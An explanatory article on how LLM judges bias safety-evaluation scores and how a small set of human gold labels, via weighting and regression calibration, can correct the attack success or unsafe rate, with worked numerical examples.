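# Correcting LLM-judge bias in safety evaluations with a small set of human labels: regression calibration and where it fails

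## What a model-graded safety score measures and why it is biased

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model produces harmful output. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, and counts how many of the outputs are unsafe. People can judge the outputs, but evaluations produce thousands and sometimes millions of them, which is too many to pay people to read. Most evaluators therefore use a second language model, the judge, which reads each output and labels it "safe" or "unsafe".

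LLM judges make systematic mistakes, so the resulting score tends to be off in a predictable direction. To correct it, an evaluator can have people label a small sample of the same outputs, estimate how the judge's verdicts relate to the human labels, and adjust the score accordingly. Regression calibration does this by predicting the human label from the judge's score. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference are other ways to adjust the score using the same small set of human labels.

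### From prompts to a reported score

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) divide safety testing into three stages in *Position*, a critique of current practice. Researchers first choose a dataset of harmful prompts, which is usually small. The common public sets hold between 100 and 500 prompts. Researchers then often run an attack, in which an algorithm or another language model rewrites a prompt to get past the tested model's refusals. Finally, the tested model generates its outputs and the judge grades them. Some judges are classifiers trained only for grading, such as those that come with the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Others are general-purpose models given a grading prompt.

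Safety evaluations usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as having worked. AI companies tend to publish the opposite measure, the share of responses judged safe. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for the model without a system prompt, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" in the same way. For consistency, "positive" will mean "unsafe" from here on, and the raw score will be the flagged rate, the share of outputs that the judge calls unsafe. A harmless response rate of 94.67% corresponds to a flagged rate of 5.33%.

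The evaluator instead wants the true unsafe rate, which is the share of outputs that a trusted source would label "unsafe". The trusted source is usually a trained person applying a written policy, and their label is called the gold label. A judge's verdict is an error only when it differs from the gold label.

A safety score can change considerably depending on how the gold label is defined. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a drug-related request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, and many answers that actively discouraged drug use still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. Those verdicts are correct if the policy forbids procedural detail, but some would be false alarms if it forbids only answers likely to help someone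 do harm. Statistical methods can't determine which policy is right, so the evaluator has to choose one first. The rest of this section assumes that the gold labels apply the chosen policy without error.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge passes, so one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.

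Suppose that a model, Model A, produces 10,000 outputs and that its true unsafe rate is 10%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. Sorting the outputs by gold label and by verdict gives these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label "unsafe" | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gold label "safe" | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All outputs | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

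The judge agrees with the gold label on 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, but it flags 18% of all outputs as unsafe when only 10% are, and half of its flags are wrong. Agreement with human labels, the figure people most often quote in a judge's favour, is a poor guide to how far off the judge's count of unsafe outputs will be.

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For Model A's judge, J is 0.90 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information about the gold label has a J of 0. For example, J is 0 for a judge that tosses a coin for every verdict, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.50, and for a judge that flags everything, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

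The statistical papers on judges mostly concern right and wrong answers, with "correct" as the positive class. If "correct" stands for "safe", their sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to the definitions above. J is the same either way, because it adds the two.

### The flagged-rate formula

Flags come from two groups of outputs. Write θ for the true unsafe rate. A share θ of the outputs is unsafe, and the judge flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is safe, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of these equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives

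flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

For Model A this is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The relation is old and uncontroversial. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) both start from it.

Collecting the terms in θ makes the structure easier to see:

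flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ.

This is a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate and rises by J points for every point of true unsafe rate. With Model A's judge, a model that never produced an unsafe output would still score 10%, and one that produced only unsafe outputs would score 90%. True unsafe rates from 0 to 100% therefore map to a range of scores only 80 points wide.

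Subtracting θ from the flagged rate leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity).

The first term is the false alarms, as a share of all outputs, and the second is the misses. When unsafe outputs are rare, the judge has thousands of safe outputs on which to raise false alarms and only a few unsafe ones to miss, so the score comes out too high. When unsafe outputs are common, the balance tips and the score comes out too low. The two terms cancel at one point, where θ equals (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of (1 − specificity) and (1 − sensitivity). For Model A's judge the crossover lies at 50%:

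| True unsafe rate | Flagged rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +10 |
| 1% | 10.8% | +9.8 |
| 10% (Model A) | 18% | +8 |
| 30% | 34% | +4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

When the true unsafe rate is 50%, the score is exactly right even though the judge gets one output in ten wrong. The rate at which the score is right changes when the judge's two error rates differ. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. If wrong answers are treated as unsafe outputs, this judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and its unsafe-rate score is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low above that.

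Both sides of the crossover occur in practice, so the same judge can make a dangerous model look safer than it is and a safe model look more dangerous. Beyer and colleagues ran the well-known GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured success rates between 71% and 85% under reasonable settings that kept a system prompt. At rates that high, misses may well outweigh false alarms. Current commercial models have low rates on standard harmful requests, where specificity matters most. A judge with a specificity of 0.97, which most people would call good, would give a perfectly safe model a flagged rate of 3%, more than half of the 5.33% that Fable 5.1 scored.

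J alone does not determine the size or direction of the bias. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 1.00 has the same J as Model A's judge and would flag 8% of Model A's outputs. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.80 also has that J but would flag 28%. J measures how much the score changes with the true rate, but the score also depends on the false-positive rate, which is its value when the true rate is zero.

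A flagged rate therefore depends on both the model and the judge. If the evaluator replaced Model A's judge with one whose specificity was 0.95, the score would fall from 18% to 13.5% even though the outputs stayed the same. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its new scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

False positives bias the score more when an attacker gets several tries at each prompt and one flagged output counts as a success. If a model never produces anything unsafe and the judge's specificity is 0.90, the chance of at least one false flag in ten tries is 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the judge's errors are independent across tries. Errors on near-identical outputs probably are not independent, which would lower the figure, but more tries would still raise the chance of a false flag. *A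 Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts this as a form of "judge-hacking" and calls it a realistic threat to evaluations. Beyer and colleagues ask researchers who use many-try attacks to account for the judge's false-positive rate and, where they can, to screen the flagged outputs by hand.

### Why more outputs do not help

Safety evaluations have a sample-size problem. With 150 prompts and 75 successful attacks, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, which is too wide to separate most competing methods. Using more prompts, the usual solution, would narrow the interval.

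Grading more outputs would not bring the flagged rate closer to the true unsafe rate of 10%, because the bias formula does not include sample size. With 10,000 outputs from Model A, the 95% interval around the flagged rate runs from about 17.2% to 18.8%. With a million, it runs from about 17.9% to 18.1%. A larger run estimates the 18% more precisely, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a wrong number. Lee and colleagues note that once the judge has graded enough outputs, the only uncertainty left in a corrected score comes from the human-labelled sample.

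### Random, shared and differential error

Random error comes from which prompts and replies happen to be sampled. If an evaluator tested Model A on 150 outputs at a time, the flagged rate might be 15% on one run and 21% on the next, and the average over many runs would settle at 18%. Random mistakes in the judge's individual verdicts, however, can bias the score. A judge that reversed one verdict in ten purely at random would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and it would produce exactly the biased score in the example. Such mistakes cancel out only when false alarms and misses are equal in number.

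The judge's systematic error is shared when its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model it grades. Suppose Model A has a true unsafe rate of 10% and Model B has one of 20%. The judge flags 18% of Model A's outputs and 26% of Model B's. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them is 8 points instead of 10 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.8 here. Given enough outputs, the raw scores still rank the two models correctly.

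Differential error removes that protection because the judge's error rates depend on which model produced the output, even among outputs with the same gold label. Suppose a third model has a true unsafe rate of 10%, the same as Model A's, but refuses at length and describes the danger it is refusing to help with. The judge misclassifies some of these refusals as compliance and flags 20% of the model's safe outputs, twice the share it flags for Model A. The flagged rate becomes 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%, nine points higher than Model A's, even though the two models are equally safe.

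Differential error has to be measured among outputs with the same gold label, because a judge's overall error rate also depends on how many outputs are unsafe. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 gives wrong verdicts on 12% of outputs for a model that is unsafe a tenth of the time and on 20% for a model that is unsafe half the time. The rates differ only because the second model produces more unsafe outputs, which this judge misclassifies more often. This is still shared error, and the flagged-rate formula accounts for it with one sensitivity and one specificity. Differential error needs a separate pair for each model. It does occur in practice, as Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges and found model-specific biases of up to 24%.

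Published comparisons can rest on much smaller differences. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 1.67 points below that of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes Opus 5.5's rate as slightly lower than Opus 5's. A difference of less than two points in the judge's specificity between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would be enough to produce the 1.67-point gap even if the models were equally harmless. The gap may well be real, since Anthropic traces most of it to answers about illegal substances. But those are also the answers in which Fable 5.1 tended to refuse and then add practical detail, which could lead a judge to grade its outputs differently from Opus 5's. Gold labels on a sample from both models would help distinguish a real difference from judge bias.

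Human labels are expensive, and an evaluator can usually afford only a few hundred. To correct a single model's score, the evaluator can label some of that model's own outputs and use the judge's errors on them to estimate its errors on the rest. Fiedler considers comparing models a more fragile use of a judge, because labels collected on one model's outputs can correct another model's score only if the judge errs in the same way on both.

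## Choosing which outputs people label

A few hundred gold labels can correct Model A's score only if the evaluator knows how the labelled outputs relate to the thousands of unlabelled ones. That relationship depends on how the evaluator chose which outputs to label. The same number of labels can give a fair or badly distorted estimate of the judge's errors, and the evaluator can't tell which from the labels alone.

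### Drawing the sample

Before labelling starts, the evaluator has to define the quantity to estimate by specifying the model, its settings, the prompts, the policy, and the counting method, which is easy to overlook. If the score is the share of prompts that yield at least one unsafe output in ten tries, the unit is the prompt, and a labeller may have to read all ten outputs to produce one gold label. If the score is an average that gives every policy area equal weight, a labelled output from a small area needs more weight than one from a large area.

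The evaluator then runs the model on all the prompts, collects the judge's verdicts, and freezes the outputs and verdicts. A random number generator picks which outputs from this run to label. With 10,000 outputs and 300 labels, each output has a 3% chance of being selected. Labeling the first 300 outputs, or ones someone noticed during debugging, would give a sample with no known relation to the rest.

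Labellers should see the outputs in shuffled order, without the model's name or the judge's verdict. A labeller who sees "unsafe" next to a borderline answer may go along with it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. A labeller who knows that an answer comes from a model with a good reputation may read it leniently, and the result would look like a judge error specific to that model. In *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence for models that take spoken input, the annotators didn't know which model had produced an answer, whether the defence was on, or how the judge had labelled the answer.

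For every labelled output, the evaluator records the gold label, the judge's verdict and the probability that the output was selected. The evaluator needs this probability when some outputs are more likely to be selected than others. If labellers skip long or disturbing outputs and label easier ones instead, the recorded probabilities are wrong, so a second labeller should label the skipped outputs.

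### Internal and external validation samples

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use a cheap measurement, such as a questionnaire, in place of an expensive one. They call a labelled sample internal if it comes from the study whose result they want to correct, and external if it comes from elsewhere. For a safety score, an internal sample comes from the run being scored. The test set a judge's developers used to measure its accuracy is external, and so are last year's labels for an earlier model.

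A random internal sample, drawn from the outputs being evaluated, shows how the judge behaves on those outputs. An external sample helps only if the judge errs in the same way on both sets of outputs, a condition called transportability. Nutrition researchers have good reason to doubt this condition because different groups eat different foods, so a food questionnaire developed for one population does not readily work in another, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains. Many of the calibration studies in that review therefore used a subsample of their own participants. When only an external sample is available, *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on errors in medical endpoints, recommends comparing the two populations closely, particularly on factors associated with the errors. For a judge, those factors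 might include the outputs' language and length, the type of attack, and how often the model continues its response after refusing.

Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe, is especially unreliable to reuse from another model because it depends on the share of outputs that are unsafe. Model A's judge has a precision of 50% when 10% of the outputs are unsafe. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 8% if 1% of the outputs were unsafe and 90% if half were. Developers who advertise a judge as "90% precise" may have measured it on a test set that was half unsafe.

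Even labels collected within a study can come mostly from outputs that don't contribute to the score a reader cares about. Lin and colleagues collected 500 labels across five models, each with and without the defence, and included outputs from two further attacks, so each combination of model and defence condition has fewer than 50 labels on average. Correcting one model's score with all 500 would mean relying mainly on how the judge scored other models' outputs.

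### Oversampling flagged outputs and weighting them back

When people label a random sample, most of their labels go to outputs that are plainly safe. Of 300 random outputs from Model A, about 30 are unsafe, and the judge will have missed about three of those. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. If 2% of patients have the condition, a random sample of 500 contains about ten cases. An algorithm that finds nine of the ten has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to almost 100%.

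The usual remedy is to label a larger share of the flagged outputs. Suppose the evaluator labels 150 of Model A's 1,800 flagged outputs and 150 of the 8,200 that the judge passed, with this result:

| | Labelled | Gold label "unsafe" | Gold label "safe" | Selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,800) | 150 | 75 | 75 | 1 in 12 | 12 |
| Passed (8,200) | 150 | 2 | 148 | 1 in 54.7 | 54.7 |

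Rates calculated directly from these labels are misleading because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only 18% of the run. The raw counts give an unsafe rate of 26% (77/300), a judge sensitivity of 97% (75/77) and a judge specificity of 66% (148/223). The true figures are 10%, 90% and 90%.

To undo the oversampling, the evaluator weights each labelled output by one divided by its selection probability. The 75 unsafe flagged outputs then stand for 900 outputs in the run, and the 75 safe flagged outputs stand for another 900. The two misses stand for 109 outputs and the 148 correct passes for 8,091. The estimated unsafe rate is now 1,009 out of 10,000, or 10.1%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are 89% and 90%.

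Bhasin and colleagues work through a more extreme case. An algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records. They find one false alarm and three misses, so the unweighted sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%. But they checked only 50 of the 1,000 unflagged patients, so the three misses represent 60 patients, and the weighted sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%. The paper's 95% interval of 55% to 68% looks far too narrow for an estimate that rests on three misses. The paper also gives an interval of 83.8% to 97.9% for the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, which implies 21 to 162 missed patients and a sensitivity between about 38% and 82%.

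Model A's sample has the same weakness. If the labellers had found four misses instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 80%. If they had found none, which would happen in roughly one draw in six, it would have been 100%. The estimate of the overall rate is steadier, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points from 150 labels in each group. A simple random sample would need about 510 labels to match that, even with the same adjustment for the judge's verdicts.

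The gain from selective labeling depends on the problem. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* found that stratified sampling and oversampling extreme values added little when waist circumference was the proxy for a direct measure of abdominal fat. Waist circumference is continuous and has no rare class, so the result is probably weak evidence about rare unsafe outputs.

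### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists who use language models to label documents have a general version of this weighting. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call it design-based supervised learning. They give every document, labelled or not, a corrected value:

corrected value = ĝ + (R / π) × (Y − ĝ).

Here ĝ is the predicted label, which in the simplest case is the judge's verdict (1 for "unsafe", 0 for "safe"). Y is the gold label, π is the selection probability, and R is 1 if people labelled the output and 0 if they did not. An output keeps its predicted label if nobody labelled it (R = 0) or if the judge was right (Y − ĝ = 0). Each error that the labellers find gets the weight 1/π to account for similar errors in the unlabelled outputs.

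In Model A's sample, each of the 75 false alarms gets the value 1 − 12 = −11, and each of the two misses gets 54.7. These values make no sense for individual outputs, but they give the right total. The judge's 1,800 flags, minus 75 × 12 for the false alarms, plus 2 × 54.7 for the misses, come to 1,009 unsafe outputs, as before.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the judge is inaccurate. People label a given output with probability π, so over many random draws R/π averages 1 and the corrected value averages ĝ + (Y − ĝ), which is Y. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The correction is still needed when the judge is highly accurate. In a later application to images, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues showed in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* that ignoring even the small errors of highly accurate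 systems can lead to substantial bias.

The guarantee requires the evaluator to know every selection probability and keep each one above zero. If an evaluation covers seven languages but its labellers read only four, outputs in the other three have zero probability of selection. Weighting the labelled outputs can't make up for the missing ones, so the corrected score describes only the four languages the labellers read.

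Within these limits, the selection probabilities can depend on anything the evaluator knows before labelling. If the judge returns a score between 0 and 1, outputs near the threshold might get a 20% chance of selection and clear-cut ones 1%. Very small probabilities are risky, though. An output with a 1% chance of selection has a weight of 100, so one unsafe answer among those the judge scored as clearly safe would raise Model A's estimated unsafe rate by one percentage point.

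### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Some evaluators label only flagged outputs, as one 2026 audit of safety judges did. This finds false alarms with the fewest labels and gives a valid estimate of precision, but it gives no information about harm that the judge missed.

Suppose people check a sample of Model A's 1,800 flagged outputs and find that half are unsafe. That implies 900 unsafe outputs, or 9% of the run. The 8,200 passed outputs might contain another 100, for a true rate of 10%, or another 1,000, for a true rate of 19%. The labels on the flagged outputs would be the same in both cases. Removing the false alarms by hand and reporting the rest therefore gives a lower bound on the true unsafe rate, with no indication of how far below it lies. Even a small random sample of passed outputs would give some information about how many unsafe outputs the judge missed.

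Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Common misconceptions about validation studies*, stress that the way researchers draw a sample determines which error rates they can take from it. For a judge, the possibilities are:

| How the evaluator picks outputs | What the unweighted labels estimate correctly |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole run | True unsafe rate, sensitivity, specificity, precision |
| Set numbers of flagged and passed outputs | Precision; share of passed outputs that are safe |
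| Set numbers of truly unsafe and truly safe outputs | Sensitivity, specificity |
| Flagged outputs only | Precision |

### Reading a published validation table

Papers that compare their LLM judge with human labels usually include a small table of agreement and error rates. Under the standard definitions, given in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, the miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of unsafe outputs, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of safe outputs. Authors do not always calculate the rates this way, so the published figures need care.

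Lin and colleagues print all four counts for their 500 outputs, so a reader can redo the division:

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label "safe" | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Gold label "unsafe" | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| All outputs | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The reported false-negative rate of 0.6% (3/500) is a share of all 500 outputs. Only 186 of them were unsafe, so the judge missed 1.6% of unsafe outputs (3/186), which is still very low. The false-positive rate is 13.7% (43/314), a much larger problem than most readers would expect from the 90.8% agreement. In all 43 false positives, the model clearly refused and then added harmless related content, such as an explanation of the danger, and the judge flagged the response.

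The 13.7% false-positive rate may be too high, because the sample may over-represent flagged outputs. The judge flagged 45% of the labelled outputs but only about 24% of outputs on the paper's main set of spoken prompts, averaged over the same five models with and without the defence. The description of the sample lists models, conditions and attacks but no selection probabilities. If flagged outputs were more likely to be selected, the unweighted false-positive rate is inflated, just as Model A's unweighted specificity was too low. Reweighting the counts to a flagged rate of 24% would lower the false-positive rate to about 6%. The sample may instead have come from harder prompts, in which case this adjustment would not apply. A recorded selection probability for each output would have shown whether to reweight.

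Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three commercial models in English and Hausa and had two experts label 270 of the 1,440 responses. They report 86.7% agreement, a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, and comment that the judge "is rarely too strict". Those rates are 26 misses and 10 false alarms, each divided by all 270 responses. The paper does not print the class totals, but the precision it reports, 94.4%, is enough to recover them:

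1. The 10 false alarms are 5.6% of the flagged responses, so the judge flagged about 178.
2. Of those, about 168 were truly unsafe. Adding the 26 misses gives about 194 unsafe responses.
3. The remaining 76 or so were safe.

The miss rate is therefore about 26/194, or 13.4%, and the false-positive rate is about 10/76, or 13.2%. Rounding in the published precision could shift each total by about two, which would barely change the rates. The judge is about as likely to flag a safe response as to pass an unsafe one, and false alarms looked rare only because there were few safe responses.

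This affects how far readers can trust the paper's conclusion that its attack success rates are "conservative lower bounds". With both error rates near 13%, the crossover point at which misses and false alarms cancel is close to 50%. The overall score of 64.8% is above that, so it is probably too low. But the judge flagged only 42.8% of responses to future-tense prompts, and only 23.3% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses to such prompts in Hausa. If the same error rates hold there, those scores are too high. Lin and colleagues call their own scores upper bounds, and that claim is better supported because their judge misses so little that the crossover is near 90% at the unweighted error rates.

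### How often evaluators validate and correct

Beyer and colleagues describe some safety researchers who verify verdicts by hand and others who never specify how they judged outputs. They propose that people check a small sample of outputs, perhaps 100, for every new attack or defence, because a new method can change a model's outputs so much that they no longer resemble the judge's training data. A random sample of 100 from Model A would contain about 90 safe outputs and 10 unsafe ones, and the judge would be expected to miss one of the unsafe ones. A sample of this size is enough to notice that a judge is failing badly, but it contains too few unsafe outputs to measure the judge's sensitivity.

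Some evaluators report how far a grader's marks are from an expert's. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports normalised mean absolute errors between 9 and 25 percentage points for automatic graders on open-ended tasks. It recommends using such graders to replace or supplement non-expert people in large evaluations. However, a mean absolute error has no sign, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether to move a score up or down.

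None of these works measures how often AI companies, benchmark bodies or government institutes check their graders against human labels or correct the scores afterwards. Public documents can leave out even more basic information. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

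Correction is already used outside safety. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026), from the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, describes using a human-labelled sample both to grade the model and to calibrate the measurement. A language model classifies thousands of records, people validate a smaller sample, and the analyst uses the errors in that sample to correct the overall proportion and state its uncertainty.

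Said and Sani could have done the same with the labels they had. Their judge flagged 66% of the labelled sample and 64.8% of the full run, so there is little sign that they oversampled either group. In the sample, about 94.4% of the flagged responses were unsafe, and so were 26 of the roughly 92 passed responses (28%). Applying those rates to the 933 flagged and 507 passed responses in the full run gives about 881 and 143 unsafe responses. The corrected attack success rate is about 71%, six points above the published figure.

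## Regression calibration step by step

The calculation that raised Said and Sani's attack success rate from 64.8% to about 71% is a simple case of regression calibration. It replaces each verdict in the full run with the share of labelled responses given that verdict that were truly unsafe, then averages those shares. The same approach works when the judge returns a numerical score, or when other features of an output, such as its length, help predict the gold label.

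### Origins in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use regression calibration to study how an exposure, such as fat in the diet, affects health when most participants have only answered a questionnaire. A smaller validation study has both the questionnaire answers and a better measurement of the exposure. *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* credits Rosner and colleagues, who published the method in 1989, with introducing it to epidemiology.

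Suppose that in the validation study, people who report one more gram of fat a day eat only 0.4 grams more on average. In the main study, each extra reported gram goes with 0.02 kilograms of extra body weight. A reported gram stands for 0.4 real grams, so the effect of a real gram is 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 kilograms. In general,

corrected slope = observed slope / calibration slope,

where the calibration slope comes from a regression of the true exposure on the reported one. When the reporting error is purely random, this slope is below 1, and the uncorrected study understates the effect. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, a paper on correction software, call it the attenuation factor.

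Safety evaluators need a different version, which Carroll and colleagues describe in a 2006 textbook. The analyst uses the validation study to predict each person's true exposure from the questionnaire, then replaces the answer with that prediction in the health regression. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* that for the usual regression models this is algebraically equivalent to correcting the slope.

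Both versions assume surrogacy, meaning that the questionnaire answer provides no information about health beyond what the true exposure provides. If people with heart disease remember their diets differently from healthy people who ate the same food, the assumption fails and the observed slope partly reflects that difference in recall.

### When the error is in the outcome

In a safety evaluation, the outcome itself is measured with error. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated how such errors affect a trial's result, using cheaper blood tests in a trial where iron supplements had raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Purely random error left the average estimate at about 6.9 but made individual estimates vary more, so the simulated trials missed the effect 38% of the time instead of about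 20%. The estimate rose to 7.2 when the cheap test also read 5% too high for everyone, and to 13.3 when it read too high only for the treated women.

With yes-or-no verdicts, by contrast, even a judge's random mistakes can bias the flagged rate. In Nab and colleagues' terms, this error is systematic, meaning that the measured outcome equals an intercept plus a slope times the true outcome, plus noise. The flagged-rate formula has this linear form, with an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of 0.80 for Model A's judge.

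Nab and colleagues correct a trial by estimating this line and inverting it, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does for a flagged rate. Regression calibration reverses the regression, predicting the gold label from the verdict. The slope is 0.49 instead of 0.80 because half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Medical researchers have begun to use this approach for outcomes too. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* adapts it to the time until a cancer progresses, as recorded in routine care. With small validation samples, its estimates varied so much that the 95% intervals were wide enough to contain the true value almost every time.

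Evaluating a single model doesn't require the surrogacy assumption, because the analysis doesn't relate the gold label to anything else. However the judge scores outputs, the expected gold label given the score, averaged over all outputs, equals the average gold label. Comparing two models does require a similar assumption.

### The procedure for one model

1. Draw a random subsample of the run and have people label it, with 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe".
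2. On the labelled outputs, fit a regression of the gold label on the judge's score and any covariates.
3. Use the fitted regression to predict the probability that each output in the run is unsafe, including the labelled ones.
4. Average the predictions.
5. Bootstrap steps 2 to 4 together to get an interval.

If the judge gives only a verdict, the regression has just two probabilities to estimate, the chance that a flagged output is unsafe and the chance that a passed output is unsafe. Of Model A's 1,800 flagged outputs, 900 are unsafe, so the first probability is 0.50. Of the 8,200 passed outputs, 100 are unsafe, so the second is about 0.012. Averaging these predictions over all 10,000 outputs gives the true unsafe rate of 10%.

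In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both probabilities. Suppose that 300 random labels come out like this:

| | Labelled | Gold label "unsafe" | Predicted probability | Outputs in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1,800 |
| Passed | 240 | 3 | 0.0125 | 8,200 |

The estimate is (1,800 × 0.50 + 8,200 × 0.0125) / 10,000, or 10.0%. The raw score was 18%, and the labelled sample alone would have given 11.0% (33/300).

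The regression in step 2 needs the inverse-probability weights if some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, unless selection depended only on the verdict. In that case, the share of unsafe outputs among the labelled flagged ones is a fair estimate for all flagged ones. In the earlier sample of 150 flagged and 150 passed outputs, the estimated probability of being unsafe is 0.50 for flagged outputs and 0.0133 for passed ones. The resulting estimate of the overall unsafe rate is 10.1%, the same as the weighted total.

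The interval has to account for the small number of labels behind the two probabilities. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* lists this adjustment as the last of three steps in regression calibration. In each round of a bootstrap, the evaluator redraws 300 labelled and 9,700 unlabelled outputs with replacement, refits the regression, and averages the new predictions. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. For this sample, a large-sample formula gives about 7.2% to 12.8%, and the bootstrap should come close. An evaluator who treated 0.50 and 0.0125 as known would report 9.7% to 10.4%, which is far too narrow.

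Redrawing the unlabelled outputs makes sense if the score is meant to describe how the model would behave on further prompts of the same kind. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) treats the evaluation set as the whole population of interest, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of outputs to label. With 10,000 outputs and 300 labels, the two approaches give almost identical intervals. When a prompt has several outputs, the evaluator should redraw whole prompts, because outputs from one prompt tend to be alike.

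The bootstrap fails if the sample contains no misses, which has about a 5% chance of happening in a random sample of 300 from Model A. Every redrawn sample would then contain no misses either, and the interval would be calculated as if the judge's sensitivity were perfect. An exact binomial calculation is safer in that case. If about 246 passed outputs are labelled and none are unsafe, up to 1.2% of passed outputs could still be unsafe, which would add one percentage point to the score.

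### Correcting for precision alone

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends that papers report an attack success rate corrected for the judge's precision. The simplest correction multiplies the flagged rate by the precision. For Model A, that gives 18% × 0.50 = 9%, the same lower bound as removing the false alarms by hand. This correction is regression calibration with the predicted probability for passed outputs set to zero.

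Ignoring the misses lowers Model A's estimate by one percentage point, but it can also move a score in the wrong direction. Said and Sani's judge had a precision of 94.4%, so multiplying by it would lower their attack success rate from 64.8% to 61.2%. The full calculation raises the rate to about 71%, because roughly 28% of the responses that the judge passed were unsafe. Gao also asks that papers report the judge's recall (sensitivity). Dividing the precision-adjusted rate by recall accounts for the misses, which gives 9% / 0.90 = 10% for Model A.

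### Why a poor judge does not bias the estimate

Suppose the evaluator fits a straight line, with predicted label = a + b × score, by ordinary least squares. Such a line always passes through the point of averages, so on the labelled outputs

a = labelled mean − b × (judge mean over labelled outputs).

The average prediction over the whole run is a + b × (judge mean over all outputs). Substituting for a gives

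estimate = labelled mean + b × (judge mean over all outputs − judge mean over labelled outputs).

In the sample above, the judge flagged 20% of the labelled outputs and 18% of the run, and the slope b is 0.50 − 0.0125 = 0.4875. The estimate is 11.0% + 0.4875 × (18% − 20%) = 10.0%, as before. A yes-or-no verdict gives the line only two points to fit, and it passes through both, so the linear and two-probability versions are the same calculation.

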